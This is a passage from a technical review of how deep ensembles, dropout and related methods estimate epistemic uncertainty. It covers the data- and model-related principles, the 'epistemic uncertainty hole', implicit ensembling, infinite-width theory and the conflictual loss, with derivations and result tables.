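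Young's hidden switch shows why the source of the data matters. In a noiseless version, the switch fully determines the label at B. The mutual information is 1 bit and the average entropy is 0, so the uncertainty is entirely epistemic by the usual measure. A single label from B removes it, but no amount of data from A reduces it, so it fails Kendall and Gal's definition of epistemic uncertainty. Young accepts the reply that "more data" was always meant to include data from elsewhere, but points out that many active-learning systems and validation tests only add data from the original source.

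The example is extreme because none of the training examples come from B. If one in 1,000 did, the expected uncertainty would be 0.37 bits after 1,000 examples and practically zero after 10,000. But many kinds of input are rare in practice, and looking for examples of them takes much less effort than collecting more of everything.

Several of these researchers conclude that an estimator should be judged by the task it serves. Mucsányi and colleagues write that there is no general uncertainty, only a range of tasks with different best methods. In *On the Need to Align Intent and Implementation in Uncertainty Quantification*, Trivedi and Nord (2025) use the term "construct drift" for computing uncertainty about one thing and using it to support a claim about another. They give the example of physics researchers, who often present the spread of a deep ensemble's predictions as uncertainty, although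 the spread guarantees neither a known error rate nor a valid posterior.

For the camera system, a task-based test would check whether one score identifies the images that a human classifies better than the network does, and whether the other identifies the images for which a second photograph helps. Researchers could run this test without agreeing on what "aleatoric" and "epistemic" mean, but they would need people to label the images and take the second photographs.

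## Ensembles that grow more certain as networks get larger (2024)

Wimmer and colleagues call deep ensembles "a de facto gold standard", and few of the criticisms so far concerned them specifically. In 2024, two papers from the French laboratory LORIA measured how the epistemic uncertainty of ensembles and other methods changes with more training data and larger networks. More data usually lowered it, with some clear exceptions. Larger networks also lowered it in almost every case, although a more flexible model can fit the same data in more ways and so should allow more disagreement.

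Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) described the effect in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*. Fellaji, Pennerath and other colleagues then stated the two requirements formally and counted how often each method meets them.

### The two principles in formal terms

A model M has two parts: a function that turns an input x and parameters θ into a predicted distribution, and a prior over θ. Let U(x; D, M) be its epistemic uncertainty at x after training on data D. The data-related principle then reads:

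if D₁ ⊆ D₂, then U(x; D₁, M) ≥ U(x; D₂, M), for every model M and input x

To compare models, one has to say what "more flexible" means. Fellaji and colleagues avoid general theories of complexity by comparing only models that nest inside each other. They call M_a a submodel of M_b if

- M_b has all the parameters of M_a and possibly some extra ones,
- freezing the extra parameters at some fixed value turns M_b's function into M_a's, and
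- M_a's prior is the prior that M_b gives to the shared parameters when the extra ones have that value.

For example, the straight line a + bx is a submodel of the parabola a + bx + cx², with c frozen at 0. If the three coefficients have independent priors, the line keeps the priors for a and b. The model-related principle reads:

if M_a is a submodel of M_b, then U(x; D, M_a) ≤ U(x; D, M_b), for every data set D and input x

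Fellaji and colleagues defend this principle by treating the explanation of a model as a summary of all the functions that its posterior still allows. The explanation is shorter if those functions resemble each other. A model with lower uncertainty than its own submodel would therefore have a shorter explanation than a restricted version of itself, which they regard as a contradiction. But they assume that restricting a model always makes the remaining functions more alike, and the earlier box with a hidden switch is a counterexample. Fixing the switch at "off" leaves only "always heads" and "always tails", which disagree completely, while the full model puts 90% of its weight on a fair random choice.

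A weaker statement about averages does hold. Let A be the shared parameters, B the extra ones and Y the outcome at x, all conditional on the data. The chain rule of information theory gives

I(Y; A, B) = I(Y; B) + I(Y; A | B)

The left side is the mutual information of the full model. The last term is the average mutual information of the submodels, one for each value at which B could be frozen, weighted by the posterior. I(Y; B) is never negative, so the full model's value is at least as high as this average. For the box, the average is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 bits, exactly the value of the full model. (Fellaji and colleagues write I(Y; A) where the average should be I(Y; A | B). For the box, I(Y; A) is only 0.007 bits. Their conclusion holds anyway.)

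### Why new data lowers mutual information on average

Fellaji and colleagues' proof for mutual information gives the data-related principle a firmer basis. Let Y be the outcome at the input of interest and Y′ a new observation, perhaps at a different input. All quantities are again conditional on the data so far.

1. Before the observation, the mutual information is H(Y) − H(Y | Θ), the total entropy minus the average entropy given the parameters Θ.
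2. After the observation, it is on average H(Y | Y′) − H(Y | Θ, Y′).
3. The average drop is the difference between these two expressions. Regrouped, it is [H(Y) − H(Y | Y′)] − [H(Y | Θ) − H(Y | Θ, Y′)].
4. The left bracket is I(Y; Y′), the information that one outcome carries about the other. The right bracket is the same quantity for someone who already knows Θ.
5. The model treats outcomes as independent given Θ, so someone who knows Θ learns nothing about Y from Y′. The right bracket is zero.
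6. The average drop is therefore I(Y; Y′), which cannot be negative.

The result holds for the coin with a flat prior. Its mutual information falls by 0.082 bits, from 0.279 bits before the first flip to 0.197 bits after it, whichever side comes up. The flip also moves the predicted chance of heads from 1/2 to 2/3 or 1/3, which lowers the entropy of the next flip by the same amount, from 1 bit to 0.918 bits.

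The formula also shows that an observation lowers the uncertainty about an outcome only to the extent that it helps predict that outcome. This is why labels from input A did not help in Young's hidden-switch problem.

Xu and Raginsky had already proved a more general version in *Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning* (2020). It covers any loss function and measures epistemic uncertainty as the extra expected loss from not knowing the parameters. They argue that a forecaster with n + 1 observations can ignore one of them, so the lowest achievable loss cannot rise with n. The loss of someone who knows the parameters does not depend on n, so the gap between the two losses cannot grow.

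Xu and Raginsky also prove an upper bound on the gap. For some losses, including log loss, the bound is roughly proportional to d/n, where d is the number of parameters and n is the number of observations. It therefore grows with the number of parameters, much like the formula for Bayesian linear regression. But an upper bound does not prove that a larger model must have a larger gap.

### When an observation should raise uncertainty

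The theorem does not cover individual observations, some of which raise mutual information for good reason. Suppose a coin lands heads either 1% or 99% of the time, with prior probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 respectively.

| Situation | Probability that the coin favours heads | Predicted chance of heads | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any toss | 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.060 |
| After one tail | 0.0001 | 0.010 | 0.0007 |
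| After one head | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.919 |
| Average after one toss | 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.019 |

A head increases the mutual information fifteenfold, even though the inference is correct. The owner was almost sure that the coin favours tails, then saw a result that this hypothesis makes very unlikely, and now has good reason to be unsure which hypothesis is true. The average mutual information after one toss is still lower than the starting value, because the model gives a head only a 2% probability. After a head, a second toss with either result makes one hypothesis 99 times as likely as the other and returns the mutual information to 0.060 bits.

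The theorem also holds only on average over observations drawn from the model's own predictive distribution. If the coin in fact favours heads, the first toss lands heads 99% of the time, and the mutual information rises to 0.91 bits on average over real tosses. The posterior is exact, so the rise comes from the badly wrong prior.

The independence in step 5 can also fail. Young gives an example in which an observation always raises the mutual information. A hidden switch and an outcome are two independent fair coin flips, and a sensor shows only whether they match. Before the reading, knowing the switch's position does not help predict the outcome, so the mutual information is 0. After the reading, the position determines the outcome, so the mutual information is 1 bit. The proof excludes this case because the sensor's reading depends on the outcome as well as the switch.

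An ordinary training set of independently labelled photographs comes much closer to meeting the theorem's conditions than this kind of sensor does. If average uncertainty keeps rising as such a set grows, the rise needs an explanation.

### The "epistemic uncertainty hole"

Fellaji and Pennerath trained ensembles of ten ResNet18s, which are 18-layer image networks, on CIFAR-10 subsets of different sizes. They measured the mutual information on the test images and divided it by its highest possible value, so that it ranged from 0 to 1.

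Uncertainty rose as the training set grew to about 1,000 images, then fell as it grew further. The estimates from small training sets were also uninformative, because correctly and incorrectly classified images received about the same uncertainty. With large training sets, misclassified images received clearly higher uncertainty.

To vary network size as well, Fellaji and Pennerath switched to plain networks with two hidden layers, whose width is easy to change. They tested ensembles of ten such networks and Monte Carlo dropout with a rate of 0.5 and 30 passes. They plotted average uncertainty as a heatmap, with network size on one axis and training-set size on the other. If both principles held, uncertainty would be highest in the corner with the largest networks and the fewest images.

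On MNIST, uncertainty fell with more data, as it should, but it also fell with larger networks. On CIFAR-10, it followed neither principle consistently. Uncertainty was high along a diagonal of the map, from small networks trained on few images to large networks trained on many. It should have peaked for large networks trained on few images, but it dipped there instead, which Fellaji and Pennerath named the "epistemic uncertainty hole". Dropout gave a similar map, with another irregularity at around 500 images that they could not explain.

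This problem did not show up in the networks' accuracy. For a given training set, larger networks were somewhat more accurate than smaller ones, with no sign of overfitting. Someone who chose a network by its test accuracy would therefore tend to choose a large one, which would be in the hole if there were few training images.

Fellaji and Pennerath then used the uncertainty of the CIFAR-10 networks to pick out photographs of house numbers. In two opposite corners of the map, the AUROC was below 0.5, so choosing the most uncertain images worked worse than guessing:

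- Large networks with few training images were in the hole, and their uncertainty was lower on the house numbers than on ordinary test images.
- Small networks with many training images had low uncertainty on ordinary test images, as they should, but even lower uncertainty on the house numbers. Fellaji and Pennerath had no explanation for this, but were confident that it was not an artefact.

Detection worked well for large networks with large training sets, which is the more common case in practice. At every size, the MNIST networks were on average more uncertain about pictures of clothing than about digits, though for ensembles the difference shrank as the networks grew.

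The thesis abstract in LORIA's *Soutenance de thèse : Mohammed Fellaji* (2025) uses the term "epistemic uncertainty hole" more broadly, for any failure of common methods to follow the two principles, not just the depression in that corner.

### How often each method follows the principles

Fellaji and colleagues repeated the experiment with more methods and a third data set, SVHN, which contains images of house numbers. The hidden layers had 128 and 64 units in the smallest network and 2,048 and 1,024 in the largest. After setting aside a fifth of the images for validation, they trained on between 0.5% and 100% of the rest, or 200 to 40,000 images for CIFAR-10. Each training set contained all the smaller ones, as the data-related principle requires, and networks of every size received the same images. The ensembles had ten members, and dropout used a rate of 0.3 and 20 passes.

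They then counted how often the average mutual information moved in the expected direction, falling with a step to the next larger training set and rising with a step to the next larger network. The table gives the share of steps that did so. The percentages are consistent with a grid of 13 training-set sizes and five network sizes, which has 60 training-set steps and 52 network steps.

| Method | More data: MNIST | More data: SVHN | More data: CIFAR-10 | Larger network: MNIST | Larger network: SVHN | Larger network: CIFAR-10 |
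|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 100% | 88.3% | 41.7% | 0% | 17.3% | 15.4% |
| Dropout | 100% | 91.7% | 76.7% | 0% | 0% | 11.5% |
| Dropout with label smoothing | 78.3% | 55.0% | 38.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Evidential network | 91.7% | 88.3% | 91.7% | 5.8% | 15.4% | 5.8% |

If network size had no effect, about half of the steps would go in each direction. The best result for network size is 17.3%, or nine steps out of 52. Flipping a fair coin 52 times would produce nine or fewer heads about once in a million attempts. This probability is only a rough guide, because neighbouring cells share training images and the steps are therefore not independent. But all twelve results for network size are far below 50%, so the trend is reversed.

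The results for the amount of data are less uniform. The ensembles' 41.7% on CIFAR-10 is 25 of 60 steps, which could occur by chance if uncertainty did not depend on the amount of data. But the ResNet18 experiment suggests that uncertainty does depend on it, rising over one part of the range and falling over another.

These percentages reflect only the direction of each change, so a tiny drop counts as much as a large one. Evidential networks can therefore score about 90% for data here, even though Shen and colleagues found that their mutual information hardly changes as the training set grows.

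Label smoothing, a common technique against overconfidence that moves a little probability in the training labels from the correct class to the others, did worst. With it, dropout's uncertainty did not rise in any of the 156 steps to a larger network. Another remedy for overconfidence, a penalty on low-entropy predictions, left dropout's results about the same. Training without weight decay did not make any of the standard methods follow the model-related principle. Only an ensemble trained with Fellaji and colleagues' own "conflictual loss", which nudges each member towards a different class, followed both principles in nearly every step.

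The methods also estimated different amounts of uncertainty. On average across the whole MNIST grid, dropout and the ensembles were almost equally accurate, at 93.3% and 93.5%, but dropout's mutual information was nearly five times as high (0.067 against 0.014).

Estimates that broke the principles could still be useful for ranking. The ensembles never followed the model-related principle on MNIST, yet their uncertainty was the best at picking out pictures of clothing, with an average AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.83 for dropout and 0.82 for evidential networks. It was also the best at picking out wrong predictions on all three data sets. On SVHN, dropout with label smoothing had followed the principles least often but was the best at detecting unfamiliar images (0.85).

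### Earlier experiments on sample size and capacity

The rise at small sample sizes had already appeared in 2023, in the supplement to Wimmer and colleagues' paper on entropy and mutual information. They trained ten-member ensembles and a Laplace approximation on growing shares of the data. For CIFAR-10 they used EfficientNet-B7, an image network with about 64 million parameters. The table gives average mutual information on a scale from 0 to 1.

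| Share of training data | Deep ensemble, CIFAR-10 | Laplace approximation, CIFAR-10 | Deep ensemble, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.232 | 0.214 | 0.0174 |
| 2% | 0.332 | 0.168 | 0.0146 |
| 5% | 0.200 | 0.166 | 0.0070 |
| 10% | 0.152 | 0.149 | 0.0045 |
| 50% | 0.084 | 0.073 | 0.0036 |
| 100% | 0.071 | 0.028 | 0.0030 |

The ensemble's uncertainty on CIFAR-10 rises between 1% and 2% of the data (roughly 500 to 1,000 images), then falls. The ResNet18s' uncertainty also began to fall at about the same point. On its own, the ensemble's rise would be weak evidence because it is only slightly larger than the scatter between ensembles. When Wimmer and colleagues formed all possible five-member ensembles from the ten networks, the average uncertainty was 0.195 at 1% of the data, with a standard deviation of 0.077, and 0.278 at 2%. But two groups found the rise independently with different architectures,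 so chance is a less likely explanation.

The Laplace approximation's uncertainty fell at every step when trained on the same kind of images, so neither CIFAR-10 nor mutual information makes the rise inevitable. Wimmer and colleagues had expected uncertainty to start at its highest and then decline. In their discussion, they remarked that uncertainty was low at small sample sizes, considering how poorly the networks performed there.

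They also varied the capacity of the learners on a small synthetic problem with two input features and four classes. They increased the maximum depth of the trees in a random forest (a collection of decision trees) and the width of the single hidden layer in an ensemble of networks. Epistemic uncertainty barely changed, although they had expected it to grow because more flexible members can disagree more. The aleatoric estimate fell considerably.

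This result neither supports the model-related principle nor shows the reversal that Fellaji and colleagues found. The set-ups differ in several ways that could matter. Here the problem had two features instead of hundreds, and each member trained on its own random resample of the data, so members could disagree for reasons other than their starting weights.

### What the 2024 experiments leave open

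Fellaji and colleagues infer from the partial failure of the data-related principle that the approximate posterior must be poor, because an exact posterior would obey the principle on average. This conclusion is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the theorem. The theorem averages over possible new training data, whereas Fellaji and colleagues averaged over test images for one growing training set. If that set contains a surprise, uncertainty can rise at many test images at once. In the coin example, every test case concerns the same coin, so averaging over a thousand of them would still give 0.919 bits after a head. The example of the coin that in fact favours heads also shows that an exact posterior with a bad prior can violate the principle on average. Neither a surprise in the training data nor a bad prior explains why the Laplace approximation behaved well on CIFAR-10 when the ensemble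 did not.

Averages over a test set can also hide violations on individual images, so even a score of 100% is compatible with many violations. If average uncertainty falls when the network grows, however, it must have fallen for at least some images, which violates the model-related principle as written.

The tested networks may also not be submodels in the full sense. Freezing the weights of a wide network's surplus units at zero turns it into a narrow one, but the definition also requires matching priors. If one reads weight decay as a normal prior, using the same weight decay for all networks satisfies this condition. If one instead reads the random starting weights as draws from the prior, as Fellaji and colleagues do for deep ensembles, the condition fails whenever wider layers start with smaller weights, which is common practice. In that case, the reversal is still surprising, but it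 is not a strict violation.

The networks were small, ranging from about 110,000 to 3.7 million weights on MNIST. For CIFAR-10, all ten ensemble members received features from the same pretrained ResNet34, so they could differ only in their last layers. Fellaji and Pennerath trained ResNet18 ensembles directly on images, but varied only the amount of data, not the size of the networks. Both papers cover only classification, and Fellaji and colleagues left open whether the results extend to regression or to more complex architectures.

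Later work shows that whether uncertainty falls as networks grow depends on the method and the architecture. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, found that it also fell with width on MNIST. Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, measured uncertainty in image networks of different sizes trained on CIFAR-10. It fell with size in vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. The model-related principle requires uncertainty to rise with size. In ResNets with 12 to 60 million parameters, it did so with IVON, a variational method, but not with dropout. Rosso and colleagues describe the ResNet comparison as preliminary.

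Rosso and colleagues paid more attention to the amount of data. Uncertainty usually fell along a power law, meaning that each doubling of the data reduced it by roughly the same proportion. But dropout became more uncertain with more data when they trained ResNets with sharpness-aware minimisation, a method that looks for solutions where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss. With Phi-2, a pretrained language model, uncertainty stayed flat as they added fine-tuning data. They suspect there was too little of it to matter after such extensive pretraining.

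The decline with size continues in much larger models. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, compared 72 sets of public language models. In some sets the models differed only in their random seed, and in others they also differed in training data or design. They measured disagreement by how much pooling the models' predictions reduces the loss. Mutual information gave similar trends. Disagreement fell as a power of the number of parameters, with exponents between 0.08 and 0.20 across the model families, including small ones they trained themselves. Making a model ten times larger therefore reduces disagreement by 17% to 37%. In their own small models, more training data changed disagreement little after an initial phase.

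Their results also bear on whether the model-related principle is a sound requirement. Under that principle, extra flexibility is a source of ignorance, but a larger language model also predicts text better. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated the error that remains after pooling, which includes mistakes that all members share and that their disagreement cannot reveal. In one model family, Delphi, a tenfold increase in size reduced this remaining error by about 53% and the disagreement by 37%. The estimate depends on how much of the loss comes from the unpredictability of the text itself, which nobody knows exactly. If the estimate is about right, members of ensembles of larger models disagree less mainly because they have less error left to make, and their disagreement accounts for a larger share of the error they still make.

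## Explanations and repairs for the loss of ensemble uncertainty (2024 to 2026)

Larger networks in an ensemble may disagree less because each makes fewer errors. But this doesn't explain the "epistemic uncertainty hole", where large networks trained on a few hundred images made many errors and still agreed. Existing experiments can partly test several other possible causes.

### A poor approximation of the posterior

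Fellaji and colleagues blame the approximate posterior. They conclude that randomness in training makes it a poor match for the exact one.

However, uncertainty can rise on average even with an exact posterior. A bad prior can cause this, as with the earlier coin that favoured heads, and so can a wrong model. Suppose a model allows a coin to land heads either 20% or 80% of the time, with prior probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, but the coin is fair. The model updates exactly by Bayes' rule. The table gives its mutual information, averaged over many series of tosses of the fair coin.

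| Tosses | Average mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.012 |
| 1 | 0.024 |
| 10 | 0.059 |
| 100 | 0.030 |
| 1,000 | 0.010 |

Uncertainty rises fivefold and then falls, much as it did in the CIFAR-10 ensembles, even though the posterior is exact. Such a rise could therefore come from a wrong model rather than a poor approximation of the posterior.

Randomness in training is also an odd explanation for the hole, because randomness normally makes ensemble members differ, and in the hole they differ too little. Fellaji and colleagues also suggest that the regulariser pulls all members towards similar outputs when there are too few data to separate them. This explanation fits better, because the hole was particularly visible with label smoothing, which draws every member towards equal class probabilities.

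### Averaging inside a wide network

Kirsch proposed an explanation called "implicit ensembling". Each layer of a wide network adds up the outputs of many units. If groups of these units behave like separate small models, a wide network is already an ensemble, so combining several wide networks produces an ensemble of ensembles.

Averaging hides disagreement in such a nested arrangement. Take several sub-ensembles of M members each. Let θ be a randomly chosen member and E the sub-ensemble it belongs to. The chain rule of information theory gives

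I(Y; θ) = I(Y; E) + I(Y; θ | E)

The total disagreement, measured as mutual information, is the disagreement between sub-ensembles plus the average disagreement within them. The sub-ensembles' averaged predictions reveal only the part between them. Averaging M independent predictions divides their variance by M. For small differences, mutual information is proportional to variance, so the disagreement between sub-ensembles of M members also falls as 1/M. If half of all members give a class a probability of 0.2 and the other half give it 0.8, the total disagreement is 0.278 bits. With many sub-ensembles of ten members each, only about 0.026 bits of this is between sub-ensembles.

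Kirsch showed the effect with networks fitted to four points on a sine curve. As each of ten sub-ensembles grew from one member to 64, the measured uncertainty fell, even between the training points. The same happened with random forests.

In another experiment, Kirsch trained 24 networks on CIFAR-10 and grouped them in several ways, from 24 groups of one to two groups of 12. As the groups got larger, the mutual information between them on photographs of house numbers fell, and using it to identify these photographs as unfamiliar became gradually less reliable. Averaging within groups accounts for only part of the fall, because there were also fewer groups to compare. Going from groups of one to groups of 12 should reduce the variance 12-fold, and comparing two groups instead of 24 nearly halves it again, for an expected reduction of 23-fold.

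These experiments confirm the arithmetic, but they don't show that a wide network is such an ensemble. Kirsch's tests on MNIST digits are more relevant. They used ensembles of ten networks, each with two hidden layers of 64 and 32 units at the base width. The AUROC measures how well mutual information distinguishes pictures of clothing from digits.

| Width | Accuracy on digits | Mutual information, digits | Mutual information, clothing | AUROC |
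|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 98.0% | 0.040 | 0.228 | 0.824 |
| 4× | 98.6% | 0.023 | 0.192 | 0.840 |
| 32× | 98.7% | 0.011 | 0.110 | 0.847 |
| 128× | 98.5% | 0.010 | 0.110 | 0.848 |

If the number of independent parts grew in proportion to the width, mutual information should have fallen roughly 128-fold. It fell fourfold on digits and twofold on clothing, where it stopped falling at 32 times the base width.

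One possible reply is that the parts of a network train together, so their predictions are correlated. If the correlation is r, averaging M parts reduces the variance to a fraction r + (1 − r)/M of its original value, which levels off at r as M grows. The hypothesis is then compatible with the table, but it is hard to refute because nobody has measured r and a suitable value can fit many gradual declines.

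The same difficulty arises with the language models studied by Ravanbakhsh and colleagues. At a fixed depth, the number of parameters grows roughly with the square of the width, so if a model's parts were independent, disagreement would fall as the parameter count to the power of −0.5. The measured exponents were between −0.08 and −0.20, so disagreement fell more slowly than it would with independent parts.

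#### Extracting sub-models

Kirsch also tried to recover the hidden disagreement from a single network. Kirsch trained ten masks on one MNIST network at 64 times the base width, keeping the network's weights fixed. Each mask keeps some rows and columns of the weight matrices and removes the rest. Training rewarded masks that gave a low loss and differed from each other. The ten resulting sub-networks disagreed nearly as much as ten separately trained networks of the same width. But the entropy of their averaged prediction was worse at detecting clothing images than the entropy of the original network's prediction.

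The experiment shows that one network can supply ten different models, but does not show that the network was already averaging such models. Kirsch trained the masks to differ and chose how strongly to reward the differences. Dropout also creates disagreement by switching units off, which need not reflect how much data the network has seen.

For large image networks, Kirsch used a method that needs no training. Many of these networks end by averaging features over a grid of positions in the photograph. Without this pooling step, each tile of the grid gives its own class prediction, and the tiles can serve as ensemble members. Kirsch used a covariance, where higher is better, to measure how closely accuracy followed the resulting uncertainty on a difficult set of ImageNet-style photographs. With the finest grid, the covariance rose from 0.046 to 0.054 for ResNet-152, but fell from 0.046 to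 0.043 for ResNeXt-101 and from 0.043 to 0.037 for the vision transformer MaxViT. Weighting MaxViT's tiles by the size of their outputs restored it to 0.043.

Kirsch calls the results "mixed but promising" and accepts that they do not establish implicit ensembling as the cause. The tiles also represent different parts of the photograph, so their disagreement isn't purely epistemic. A tile centred on a dog and one centred on grass may disagree even if the network has nothing left to learn.

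### The limit of infinite width

Kirsch links implicit ensembling to the theory of infinitely wide networks but calls the connection speculative. Ensemble members with different random starting weights do not generally reach the same function in the infinite-width limit, although Kirsch says they always do.

Lee, Xiao and colleagues showed in 2019 that very wide networks trained by gradient descent behave like models that are linear in their weights. With squared loss, the trained network's prediction at an input x is

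f(x) = f₀(x) + k(x) · (y − f₀)

Here f₀(x) is the network's prediction before training, and y − f₀ lists the gaps between the targets and the initial predictions at the training points. The vector k(x) determines how much each gap affects the prediction at x. In the limit, it depends on the architecture and the training inputs but not on the starting weights. All members therefore share k but have different initial functions f₀. At a training point, the correction cancels the initial function exactly and every member predicts the target. Elsewhere, some of the initial function generally remains, so the members still disagree.

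In 2020, He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh built on this result and found that the remaining spread of an ordinary ensemble is not generally that of a Bayesian posterior. They proposed correcting it by adding an untrained random function to each member, a method closely related to randomized prior functions.

A linear model with two weights shows the same effect. Suppose every training input is (1, 0), so the second weight never affects the loss and keeps its starting value. The spread of the members' predictions at the input (1, 1) is then exactly the spread of that weight's starting values. In Young's general formula for linear models with more weights than examples, the variance of the members' predictions equals the variance of the starting weights times the squared length of the part of the input outside the span of the training inputs. In tests with 60 weights, 20 examples and 256 members,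 the formula had a median error of 1.9%.

Kirsch's claim does hold if every network's output starts at zero. Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024) studied an example in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*. They used random-feature models, in which the hidden weights are random and fixed and only the output weights train, starting from zero. Ensemble members then differ only in their random hidden units, and this difference vanishes as the number of units grows.

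Under the theory, disagreement between standard networks can level off above zero as width increases. The results for clothing images in the MNIST table are compatible with this, although those networks had finite width and were trained with a classification loss instead of squared loss.

### Undertraining on small data sets

The training schedule may explain why uncertainty was low when there were few images. Fellaji and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 for up to 700 passes, whatever the size of the training set, so at a fixed batch size, 200 images allow about 1/200 as many weight updates as 40,000 images. They also used the validation loss for early stopping. Large networks can overfit 200 images quickly, so early stopping may select weights from the start of training, when the ensemble members agree because they have learned little and still give all classes similar probabilities.

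De Jong and colleagues avoided this problem by making more training passes over smaller datasets, and the mutual information of their CIFAR-10 ensembles correlated closely with the error rate. This supports the undertraining explanation, but a correlation over only seven dataset sizes could be close even if mutual information rose slightly at first, and the two studies used different networks. A direct test would repeat Fellaji and colleagues' experiment with the same number of updates for every training set and no early stopping.

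Undertraining is less likely to explain the effect of network size. In Kirsch's MNIST tests, the networks trained for 100 passes and reached at least 98% accuracy at every width, but disagreement still fell as width increased.

### Whether larger networks should be less certain

The decline in ensemble uncertainty with size is a fault only if the model-related principle is sound. The example of the box with a hidden switch showed that the principle can fail for a particular submodel. It is also unclear what the principle requires of trained networks, because some sources of variation can grow with size while others shrink.

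One case is a linear model with D weights and 100 noisy training examples, where the features are independent and normally distributed and both the features and the noise have variance 1. Gradient descent from zero finds the smallest weights that fit the data exactly. If the noise in the outcomes were redrawn, a typical prediction would vary with variance 100/(D − 101). If the starting weights are instead random with variance 1/D, the average variance between ensemble members is (D − 100)/D by Young's formula.

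| Weights | Variance from noise in the training data | Variance from starting weights |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.01 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.90 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The larger model is less sensitive to noise in its training data but more sensitive to its starting weights. An ensemble trained on one data set would show only the second effect, so it would obey the model-related principle in this example. The decline in real ensembles must come from something the example leaves out, such as training that changes the hidden features.

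In Dern and colleagues' random-feature models, disagreement between members does fall with size. They prove that when each model has more features than training examples and no weight penalty, the average of infinitely many models equals the prediction of a single infinitely wide one. The variance between members is their average squared distance from this average, so it equals

average of (prediction of one member − prediction of the infinitely wide model)²

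Disagreement between ensemble members at an input therefore indicates how much the prediction would change if the network were wider. It shrinks as the members get wider, even when there is very little data. Dern and colleagues conclude that this disagreement generally can't be interpreted as Bayesian or frequentist uncertainty, although it resembles the variance of a Gaussian process if the features are normally distributed.

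Earlier experiments had suggested the same for ordinary deep networks. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022), Abe, Buchanan and colleagues compared ensembles with single, larger networks, for example four ResNet-18s with one network four times as wide. According to Dern and colleagues' summary, the predictions were strongly correlated across inputs, including out-of-distribution ones. Abe and colleagues concluded that an ensemble's variance reflects sensitivity to model capacity more than a lack of data. On this view, an ensemble improves predictions little more than a larger network would, and disagreement among its members may not reliably indicate where more labels would help.

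Ravanbakhsh and colleagues predict that, beyond some size, an ensemble of language models will beat a larger single model with the same budget. Pooling an ensemble's members and enlarging a single model both reduce the loss, but both gains shrink as models grow. The gain from pooling shrinks more slowly, so they expect it to overtake the gain from extra size. In their tests, the gap generally narrowed as models grew, but most ensembles still lost to the larger model. Some won on specialised material such as chess games, chemical formulas and mathematical proofs, where the members disagreed more.

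Even if ensembles win in the end, this would not rescue the model-related principle, because their disagreement would still fall with size.

### The conflictual loss

Fellaji and colleagues did not try to explain the decline fully before proposing a repair. Since members agreed too much on small data sets, they gave each member a slight preference for a different class. The member assigned to class c minimises

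−Σ [log P(true class) + 0.05 · log P(class c)]

where the sum runs over the training examples. This is like adding one invented example of class c for every 20 real ones. An ensemble needs at least one member per class, so ten classes require ten networks.

Like label smoothing, this "conflictual loss" makes each member less confident, but it pushes the members towards different answers instead of the same one. Ensembles trained with it satisfied the data-related principle in 97% to 100% of steps and the model-related principle in 96% to 100%. Fellaji and colleagues had designed the loss for the data-related principle and did not expect it to work so well for network size. They suspect that larger networks amplify the disagreement the loss creates.

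The table compares standard and conflictual ensembles, averaged over all network and training-set sizes. Both AUROC rows use mutual information as the score.

| Measure | MNIST, standard | MNIST, conflictual | SVHN, standard | SVHN, conflictual | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, conflictual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.014 | 0.245 | 0.079 | 0.427 | 0.102 | 0.507 |
| Accuracy | 93.5% | 93.9% | 69.0% | 69.3% | 61.6% | 61.8% |
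| AUROC, unfamiliar images | 0.883 | 0.862 | 0.772 | 0.782 | 0.691 | 0.742 |
| AUROC, wrong predictions | 0.934 | 0.932 | 0.826 | 0.782 | 0.748 | 0.741 |

With the extra disagreement between networks, accuracy did not fall, and detection of unfamiliar images clearly improved on CIFAR-10. But detection of wrong predictions got slightly worse on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and clearly worse on SVHN.

#### Ignorance or built-in disagreement

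A coin example shows the effect of the loss alone. Suppose a coin lands heads in 7 of 10 flips, and two ensemble members each estimate its chance of heads. The member that favours heads minimises its loss at 0.714, and the one that favours tails at 0.667. After 700 heads in 1,000 flips, their estimates are still 0.714 and 0.667. The preference applies to every example, so its strength grows with the data and more data doesn't reduce its effect. Copying every training example would also leave the optimum unchanged. The same problem keeps evidential networks' uncertainty from vanishing.

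The disagreement also remains when the labels are certain. Suppose an image certainly belongs to the first of ten classes. With unlimited data and flexible networks, the first member gives this class a probability of 1, while each of the others gives it 0.952 and puts the remaining 0.048 on its own class. Their mutual information is then 0.14 bits, so the loss fails the requirement that epistemic uncertainty should vanish with unlimited data, although uncertainty can still fall towards 0.14 bits at almost every step.

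The optimum at the training images doesn't depend on the amount of data, so the fall in the experiments must come from how the networks train and generalise to test images. Randomized prior functions also build in disagreement, but with them the data can remove it.

Spreading a fixed number of invented examples over the whole training set would make the preference fade. With one invented flip per member, the gap between the two coin estimates would be 0.091 after 10 flips and 0.001 after 1,000. The uncertainty would vanish too quickly, because the gap would shrink roughly as one over the number of flips, while the standard error of the observed frequency shrinks only as one over the square root of that number.

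The need for one network per class is another obstacle. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so even the smallest conflictual ensemble would require 1,000 networks.

#### An independent test

Grefsrud and colleagues tested the conflictual loss on synthetic two-class problems and found that, far from the data, it did no better than the other neural methods. The ensemble's ReLU networks gave one class a probability of nearly 1 there, and the uncertainty was close to zero, as expected from the theorem on ReLU networks. The loss encourages members to disagree only at the training points. Far from those points, slight differences in which class the members prefer matter little if the same class's score grows fastest in both. Replacing the ReLUs with tanh units raised the uncertainty without reducing accuracy for some data sets and amounts of data, but not all.

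### Other ways to add disagreement

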